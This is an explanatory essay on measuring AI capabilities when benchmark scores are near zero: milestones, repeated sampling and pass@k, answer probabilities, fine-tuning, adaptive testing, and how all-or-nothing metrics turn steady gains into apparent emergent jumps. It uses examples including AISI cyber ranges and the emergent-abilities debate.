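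A bigger problem is that the steps come in order. A model that gets stuck at step 11 never reaches step 12, so its count doesn't measure how well it would do on the remaining 21. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for example, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such results can't show whether a model lacked the security skill for a particular step or failed to keep a long plan going. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

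Evaluators can get around a blocked step by restarting the model just after it. If they start many attempts at each milestone, they can estimate the chance of reaching the next one, then multiply these estimates to get the chance of completing the whole task. With five stages and a 40% success rate at each, that chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Twenty ordinary attempts would probably all fail, but twenty attempts at each stage would give a usable estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. The multiplication assumes that every successful attempt passes through the listed milestones, but a capable model may find another route.

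Alternative routes matter even more on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI didn't plant a route for models to find, so there is no ready-made list of steps like the one for The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

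These headline results count only full solutions, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the start or close to the end. AISI's experience with the earlier ranges didn't lead it to expect the result either. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

A change from never solving a task to always solving it need not mean an enormous gain in ability. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts. Twelve failures would put its success rate below 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes put its rate above 76%, each with 95% confidence. Those limits are only 2.4 units of log-odds apart. The real difference could be much larger, but we can't determine that from the solve counts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or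 different prompts. All the models had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore compare the models under those conditions and don't measure the danger to a real company.

### Many attempts at the same task

Evaluators can also keep the strict definition of success and make enough attempts for rare successes to show up. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a task until the model has produced a set number of correct ones, r. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A fixed test of 100 attempts can't measure a success rate of one in 100,000, but PassUntil can if it runs long enough.

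The precision depends on the number of successes. The typical error is about 1/√r of the success rate itself, so 25 successes give an estimate that is usually within about 20%, whether the true rate is 10% or 0.001%. Stopping at the first success is risky because lucky early successes inflate the average estimate. When a single success ends the sampling, the average value of 1/K is

−p·ln(p)/(1 − p)

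where p is the true success rate. For p = 0.1%, this comes to 0.69%, almost seven times too high. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, but it requires at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues found that small language models that scored equally badly on ordinary tests were improving steadily with size. On the tasks that followed their formula, −ln(p), where p is the success rate, fell as a power of the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each doubling in size therefore multiplied −ln(p) by the same factor. If the factor were 0.7, a model with a success rate of 0.01% would rise to 0.16%, 1.1%, 4.2% and 11% over four doublings. The team used the formula to predict the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and the prediction was off by 0.05%. In another case, success rose faster than the formula allowed, so measuring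 very low success rates more precisely doesn't guarantee that progress will look steady.

Other researchers fix the number of attempts at k and report pass@k. They usually make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. The estimate for a task is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimated pass@100 is 19%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k, and the floor is back.

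*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, showed that weak models can solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics.

The programming result is better evidence of ability, because random text would almost never pass the tests used to check a program. Many mathematics problems have a short number as their answer, and guessing whole numbers from 0 to 99 at random would almost always hit any given answer in that range within 1,000 attempts. To check this concern, Brown and colleagues read a larger model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. That is reassuring about the larger model,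 but it doesn't show how Pythia-160M reached 57%.

In their curves, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power of k. When most tasks have at least one success, this quantity is nearly equal to the average failure rate. The pattern is puzzling because, with independent attempts, the failure rate on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power of k.

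Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that failure falls exponentially with repeated attempts on each task, and showed that the average falls more slowly because success rates vary across tasks. For example, if every task on a benchmark has a success rate of 50%, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/2^k. If the success rates are instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks much more slowly as k grows.

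| Attempts per task | Average failure, all tasks at 50% | Average failure, evenly spread tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% |

On the second benchmark, the model soon solves the easy tasks. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate p below about 1/k, so the average failure rate is roughly proportional to the share of such tasks. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is a power law. When success rates are evenly spread, b = 1. If a benchmark has few extremely hard tasks, the failure rate falls faster than a power law. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the failure rate levels off at the share of those tasks.

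This lets evaluators predict results for large k with less computing. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of success rates from fewer attempts and calculated the power law from it, which they found could reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. But results for large k depend most on the tasks the model hasn't solved yet. When nearly every task on a benchmark has zero successes, the shape of the distribution near zero is mostly an assumption.

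Cost limits the method too. Sampling thousands of short answers from a small model is cheap, but on Zero Energy, 10,000 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution would come to $1.68 million. The attempts also have to be independent and automatically checkable, because a person who had to read 10,000 answers to find the one correct attempt would be doing most of the work.

### The probability of the correct answer

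For short answers, evaluators can often calculate a tiny success rate directly. They feed the model the question followed by the correct answer and multiply the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 20%, 5% and 10%, its overall probability is 0.1%. Evaluators would need to sample about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once, but they can calculate its probability with one pass through the model.

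The result is precise, but it applies to only one wording. That may be good enough for a question whose answer is "Paris", although "The capital is Paris" is also right. It doesn't work for a computer program. If a model gives an average probability of 90% to each of the 2,000 tokens in a reference solution, the probability of the whole solution is less than one in 10⁹¹. The same model might still write a working program on every attempt, using different code from the reference. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the score still leaves out the other correct programs.

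Reasoning models cause another difficulty because they write out a line of thought before answering, and the probability of the correct answer depends on what they have written. Evaluators can sample many lines of thought and average the probability of the correct answer after each one, but this works badly when good reasoning is rare. If one line of thought in 1,000 leads to the right answer, fifty samples will miss it 95% of the time. The average will then be close to the probability the model gives the correct answer after bad reasoning, so the score will again miss the model's rare successes.

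A higher probability for the right answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is close to succeeding, because a wrong answer may still be more probable. Evaluators can check this on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, but on open questions they can't list every possible wrong answer. Finally, they need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often restrict for their commercial models.

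### Fine-tuning weaker models

Models can also fail a task because they don't understand what it asks for, even when they have much of the skill it requires. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one kind of task, can remove that obstacle. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used it in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) to look for abilities that ordinary tests of the same models couldn't detect.

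Researchers plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. When models saw only a few examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below some threshold, and then it began to rise. Fine-tuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a formula for how the threshold moved, and extrapolated back to predict how low the loss has to get before a model with no fine-tuning starts to succeed.

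They tested the method on four benchmarks on which larger models already scored above the floor, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. In some cases, they could accurately predict from small models' results alone whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed. This is useful but doesn't predict very far ahead, because developers in the early 2020s quadrupled the compute used to train language models about every seven months.

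Fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of revealing it. This matters little for Snell and colleagues' purpose, which is to test whether the extrapolation predicts the larger models correctly, but it matters a lot for any claim that the weaker model had the ability all along. The amount of fine-tuning data gives some indication of which happened. A hundred examples can teach a model to give its answer as a single number, but they are unlikely to teach it arithmetic from scratch. If success takes a hundred thousand examples, the ability probably came from the fine-tuning.

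The method also needs a series of similar models at different levels of loss, permission to train them, and plenty of examples that aren't in the test. ProgramBench could meet the last condition, because Yang and colleagues' procedure for turning open-source software into tasks can also generate training data. Humanity's Last Exam would be much harder to extend, because specialists write its questions.

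### Choosing tasks to suit the model

The remaining method is to stop giving weak models tasks that are far too hard for them. A task is most informative when a model passes it about half the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, by Hofmann and colleagues, turns this principle into a procedure borrowed from computerised exams. The researchers first use the results of many other models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. Testing a new model then goes as follows:

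1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. Find the unused question that provides the most information at that ability.
3. Give the model the question and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the question budget runs out.

If the first questions are far too hard for a model, the procedure switches to easier ones after a few failures, then back to harder ones when the model starts to succeed. Two models may answer entirely different questions and still get ability estimates on the same scale.

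On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues got less noisy and more valid results than with randomly selected questions, using fifty times fewer questions. They judged validity by how well the estimates predicted a model's performance on other benchmarks meant to test the same ability. Most of the gain in validity came from estimating ability instead of accuracy, while the choice of questions mainly reduced the noise.

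However, the procedure doesn't work on a benchmark that every model fails. Without any successes, there is no way to estimate how the tasks differ in difficulty, and there are no easier tasks to switch to. The easier tasks have to come from somewhere else, and they have to draw on the same ability as the hard ones, which is a strong assumption. Brute-force program search solved a fair number of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none in ARC-AGI-2, so success on the easier set didn't mean that a system was making progress toward solving the harder one.

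AISI uses a simpler version of the same idea. Its short cyber tasks have four levels of difficulty, from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Even when the best models could barely do the beginners' tasks, those tasks could still distinguish between models. No model completed an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level.

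The longest tasks in the collection have since become too easy. Under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of them every time. AISI keeps the limit even though it understates what the models can do, because without it success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. Lowering the limit makes the same tasks harder, which can keep them informative for a while, but the resulting estimate is for a model working under that limit.

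The methods differ in what they require from the evaluator and in what has to be true for their results to say something about full success:

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Tasks with parts that evaluators can grade separately | A higher share of correct parts means a system is closer to a working whole |
| Sub-questions and milestones | A list of steps, written in advance | Successful attempts go through those steps, and the later ones are not much harder |
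| Many attempts | Cheap attempts and an automatic check that guesses can't pass | Attempts are independent, and rare successes come from the intended ability |
| Probability of the correct answer | Access to the model's probabilities, and short answers with few possible wordings | The correct answer will eventually overtake the wrong ones |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | A series of models to train, and many extra examples | The threshold moves with the amount of data in a regular way |
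| Choosing tasks to suit the model | A large pool of tasks of known difficulty, including some that the model can solve | Easy and hard tasks measure the same ability |

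## How a nonlinear metric turns steady gains into a jump

A system can get steadily better at the parts of a task while the share of tasks it fully solves stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The scoring formula alone can produce this pattern. A metric is nonlinear in some measure of performance if equal gains in that measure don't add equal amounts to the score. For example, all-or-nothing scoring is very nonlinear in the number of correct steps.

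### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has k steps and a system must get every one of them right. Its chance of success is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right after a correct first step, and so on. If all these chances equal the same per-step success rate p, then

P(success) = p^k

| Per-step success rate | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
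| 80% | 33% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The per-step success rate p behind a given score is the k-th root of that score, where k is the number of steps. With 20 steps, a score of 5% requires p = 0.861 and a score of 95% requires p = 0.997, so almost the whole rise happens within the last 14 percentage points of per-step success. Improving from 30% to 70% per step raises the score only from practically zero to 0.08%, and a system at 70% would still score zero on a set of 200 such tasks about 85% of the time.

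The slope of the curve is k·p^(k − 1). At p = 99%, one more percentage point of per-step success adds about 17 points to the 20-step score, while at p = 50% it adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, s. Solving p^H = s gives

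H = ln(s)/ln(p)

H, the task length that a model has an even chance of completing, is about 7 steps when the accuracy per step, p, is 90%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy near the top of the scale therefore make much longer tasks possible.

They then tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

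The per-step rate was therefore not constant. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The effect matters more for partial credit than for all-or-nothing scoring, because a run with one error has already failed under all-or-nothing scoring.

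Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. The researchers measured how many numbers each model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The maximum was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step was constant, these results correspond to error rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% per number. All three models would score nearly 100% on a test of single steps, but the formula gives scores of 81%, 36% and 2% on tasks with 2,000 steps.

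Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Across 800 runs at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right 87% of the time when the task ended there, but only 72% of the time when the task continued to step 48. In a further experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On tasks like these, p^k with a fixed p underestimates how steeply success falls with length.

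### Task length and time horizons

Most real tasks don't come with an agreed list of steps, so researchers often measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). The time horizon T is the length at which this equals one half, so T = ln(2)/λ and

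P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

T works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

Now suppose that every task on a benchmark takes a person eight hours, and that the time horizon of the best model keeps doubling:

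| Time horizon | Score with a constant failure rate | Score with a declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 74% |

With a constant failure rate, the score goes from almost nothing to 50% in three doublings, although no doubling is special.

The last column uses a later correction. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, 2^(−(t/T)^κ), to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower κ means that failures become rarer as a task goes on. κ was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most, so the table uses 0.6. With this value, the score starts higher and rises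 much more gently than it does with a constant rate.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also points to a gentler curve. It found that a model's time horizon is four to six times the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The constant rate predicts a factor of 3.1, and a κ of 0.6 predicts 6.6.

However, such a curve can't show that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Ruiqi Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. On average it fails 27% of one-hour tasks. Going from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks lowers its average success rate only from 36% to 25%, because nearly all its successes at those lengths come from the easier tasks. The average failure rate appears to decline, although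 it is constant for every task. Both explanations lead to the same gentler curve, so the choice between them makes little difference when predicting how suddenly a benchmark score will rise.

### Pass marks

Scores can also jump on tasks that don't involve a chain of steps. In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a benchmark to a one-metre hurdle. As an athlete trains, they jump steadily higher, but their chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply around the point where they can jump one metre.

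A benchmark works like this when graders judge the quality of an answer on a continuous scale and then count only answers above a pass mark. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the resulting score as P(Z > τ), where Z is the quality of an answer and τ is the pass mark. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution around the system's average, and the pass mark is 70 points out of 100. The speed of the rise then depends on how much quality varies from answer to answer:

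| Average quality | Pass rate, standard deviation of 5 points | Pass rate, standard deviation of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 60 | 2% | 25% |
| 65 | 16% | 37% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 84% | 63% |
| 80 | 98% | 75% |

Both systems improve by five points at a time, but only the more consistent one appears to make a breakthrough. If its answers didn't vary at all, its score would go from 0% to 100% the moment its quality passed 70.

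The pass mark also determines when the rise happens. If a system's quality averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5, it passes half the time when the mark is 70 and 2% of the time when the mark is 80.

### Powers and repeated attempts

Some metrics raise a measure of performance to a power. For example, ARC-AGI-3's scoring is based on the square of a system's efficiency relative to a person. If a person needs 100 actions and a system needs 1,000, the system's efficiency is 0.1 and its score is 1%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, so a system that needs 500 actions scores 4% and one that needs 250 scores 16%.

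But squaring is a fairly mild distortion. For the score to go from 5% to 95%, the ratio must rise from 0.22 to 0.97, which is most of its scale. With a 20-step chain, the same rise in score happens over a much smaller part of the underlying scale.

Requiring repeated success can lower a score as much as requiring a long chain of correct steps. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 21%.

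Such a rule can give nearly every system a score of zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, counts a task as passed only if an agent makes every decision correctly in all three attempts. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents scored zero and the best scored 11%. An agent that scores zero under this rule may succeed some of the time or never. The model GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, failed all 18 tasks in one group on every attempt, so a more lenient rule would not have raised its score.

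### What makes the rise gentler

The formulas so far assume that every task is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a system never repairs a mistake. Real benchmarks usually break all three assumptions.

Variation in difficulty can remove the jump almost completely. Compare a benchmark made up entirely of 20-step tasks with a mixed one, in which a quarter of the tasks have 2 steps, a quarter have 10, a quarter have 50 and a quarter have 250. Suppose each new system makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

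| Errors per step | All tasks have 20 steps | Mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 12% | 29% |
| 5% | 36% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 50% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.625% | 88% | 72% |
| 0.3125% | 94% | 82% |

On the mixed benchmark, every halving of the error rate adds 10 or 11 points. Scores on the individual groups still rise steeply, but at different times. When errors fall from 5% to 1.25% per step, the score on the 50-step tasks goes from 8% to 53%, while the 2-step tasks gain only 7 points and the 250-step tasks only 4. The mixed score rises steadily because the task lengths vary by a factor of 125. A benchmark whose makers keep only very hard tasks has much less variation and will rise more suddenly.

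A smooth average can hide sudden gains on particular tasks. Zhilin Zhao describes a model of learning in which a system acquires many separate skills, each all at once, with common ones first. The total error falls smoothly even though no single skill improves gradually. Averages can also create a jump. If a system falls from 60% to 40% on the easy half of a benchmark while rising from 0% to 20% on the hard half, its overall score stays at 30%. Once the easy half stops getting worse, the same rate of progress on the hard half makes the overall score rise suddenly.

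Correlated errors can greatly change how often a system completes multi-step tasks. Suppose a system gets 90% of the steps right on average. If its errors are independent, it completes 12% of 20-step tasks. But if it misreads the instructions in one run out of ten, gets every step wrong in that run and makes no errors in the others, it completes 90% of the tasks.

The same is true of repeated attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that the chance of k successes in a row is the single-attempt rate to the power k only if the attempts are independent, and that in practice results often deviate from this. As with pass@k, differences between tasks make the formula wrong for the benchmark as a whole, even if the attempts are independent. A system that always solves half the tasks, and solves the rest 20% of the time, averages 60% on one attempt and 50% on twenty in a row. If it solved every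 task 60% of the time, it would average 0.004% on twenty in a row.

Measured results look much more like the first case:

| System and benchmark | One attempt | All k attempts | Single-attempt rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, k = 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Thinkingbox, k = 20 | 58% | 47% | 0.002% |

The first row comes from *Beyond pass@1* (2026). The second comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested models on 507 tasks from business workflows. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second when all twenty attempts had to succeed. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts but solved only 18% all twenty times.

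In other data sets too, requiring repeated success lowers scores much less than p^k suggests, so the later rise is also smaller. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one was enough. If every task were equally hard and a model solved half of them at least once in three attempts, the drop would be more than fiftyfold. In METR's data, according to an analysis that Ruiqi Zhao cites, repeated runs of the same model on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

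Self-correction also reduces the effect of errors on a chain of steps. If a system gets a step wrong with probability q and notices and fixes the error with probability c, its chance of completing k steps is (1 − q(1 − c))^k. With 20 steps and a 10% error rate, fixing half the errors raises success from 12% to 36%, and fixing nine out of ten raises it to 82%. For a fixed c, success depends less on getting each step right the first time, so it rises more gradually as first-try accuracy improves.

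Self-correction can make the jump steeper if it improves at the same time as accuracy. On a 20-step task, a system that cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% per step, and goes from fixing none of its errors to fixing 80%, raises its success rate from 12% to 82%. In practice, accuracy and self-correction may well have improved together. METR compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

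### Steady on which scale?

Whether a score jumps depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the number of steps that a system can complete with an even chance keeps doubling, and each step has the same success rate:

| Steps completed half the time | Per-step success rate | Score on 20-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 84% | 3% |
| 8 | 92% | 18% |
| 16 | 96% | 42% |
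| 32 | 98% | 65% |
| 64 | 99% | 81% |

All three columns describe the same progress. It appears to accelerate in the first, whose logarithm rises in a straight line, and to slow down in the second. In the third, it doesn't show at first and then appears suddenly. Sinha and colleagues used the contrast between the first two columns to argue that tests of short tasks can create an illusion of slowing progress. Similarly, someone looking only at the third column could wrongly conclude that nothing happened until the system reached four steps.

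Whether the gains behind a jump are small also depends on how they are measured. For the 20-step score to go from 5% to 95%, the per-step success rate has to rise by only 14 percentage points, but the per-step error rate has to fall 54-fold, from 13.9% to 0.26%. In log-odds, the per-step success rate has to rise by 4.1 units, compared with 5.9 for a single-step task. An endlessly long chain would need about the same rise as the 20-step one, so chaining steps shortens the rise by only about 30% on this measure. Chaining mainly delays the rise. With 20 steps, the per-step rate has to be 3.3 units higher than with one step for the score to reach 50%.

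No neutral scale can settle which description is right. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), gives the chance that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b. If we instead define ability as A = e^θ and difficulty as B = e^b, the formula becomes A/(A + B). Both versions give the same chance of success for every system on every task, so test results can't show which is right. But a system that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 on the first scale appears to improve steadily, while on the second it goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 and appears to accelerate.

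Any rescaling that keeps the order of systems works equally well, as long as the formula changes to match. Benchmark results can therefore show that one system is better than another at a kind of task, but not that one improvement in ability was twice as large as another, unless someone first chooses a unit. This is true even when tasks are measured in human working time, which has a natural unit. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks adds one hour and going from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks adds eight, but the data don't show whether these are equal gains in ability.

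This weakens two common claims. People who say that a sudden rise in a score proves a sudden rise in ability assume that the score is the right unit. Others say that ability "really" grew smoothly and the metric only made it look sudden, but they assume that per-step success or some other smooth measure is the right one. The dispute over sudden abilities in language models is partly about which measure to use.

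### When the strict score is the useful one

Strict metrics often measure what a user cares about, so replacing them with partial credit isn't always a correction. *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues this for reasoning in particular, where one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Barak compares such tasks to tossing k coins that must all land heads, and concludes that not all sudden abilities are a mirage. He adds that people often can't break a task into predictable parts before anyone has solved it. So even a precise forecast of a model's training loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will be able to do.

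Whether partial success is worth anything depends on the cost of repairing it. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a 20-step task and 10 minutes to check an AI system's attempt at it. In one kind of work, any error means that the person has to do the whole task again. In another, the person can fix each wrong step separately in three minutes. The average time the person spends is then:

| Per-step success rate | Start over after any error | Fix each wrong step |
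|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 63 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |

When any error means starting over, the system wastes time until its per-step success rate reaches about 91%. The time it saves rises in direct proportion to the all-or-nothing score, so the jump in that score is a real jump in usefulness. When the person can fix each step, the system saves 38 minutes at a per-step success rate of 80%, and the time saved rises in direct proportion to partial credit. An all-or-nothing benchmark for this second kind of work would score the system at 1% at that success rate, even though it was saving more than half the person's time.

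## Are sudden abilities in language models produced by the metric?

A nonlinear metric can turn steady gains into a jump, but that doesn't prove it caused the jumps researchers have reported in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such reports. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph against training compute, scores for an emergent ability stay near random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. They argue that nobody could predict this rise by extending the curve for smaller models.

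One example of a sudden jump is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. The score of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one solved example in the prompt, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed.

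The evidence for a sudden change is stronger for GPT-3, whose arithmetic score jumped between two models that differed in training compute by a factor of two. The PaLM model before the jump had 62 billion parameters and used about a ninth of the compute of the model after it, so the score could have risen gradually at sizes in between that nobody trained. Abilities also don't appear at a fixed scale. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not.

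Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. Its makers, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), proposed two measures of how scores respond to scale. "Linearity" is high when a score improves steadily, and "breakthroughness" is high when it improves suddenly. The formula for sudden improvement, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), is

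± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. Five models that score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 get a value of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60 get 59. But the formula doesn't account for how much larger each model is than the last. Four small models of nearly equal size followed by a much larger one could get a high value even if ability rose in a straight line with model size.

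### The case that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the loss per token, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they let it follow a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is p^L, as in any chain of steps. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. With α = −0.5 and answers of five tokens, the two measures could look like this:

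| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 0.4 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 26 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 102 billion | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time. A short test therefore makes the jump look even more abrupt. Testing very few large models has a similar effect because it leaves out the intermediate scores.

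The researchers checked this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

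Rescoring the same outputs changes only the metric, so the result is strong evidence that accuracy exaggerated the suddenness on these tasks. However, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and four data points can't show that the curve is smooth between them.

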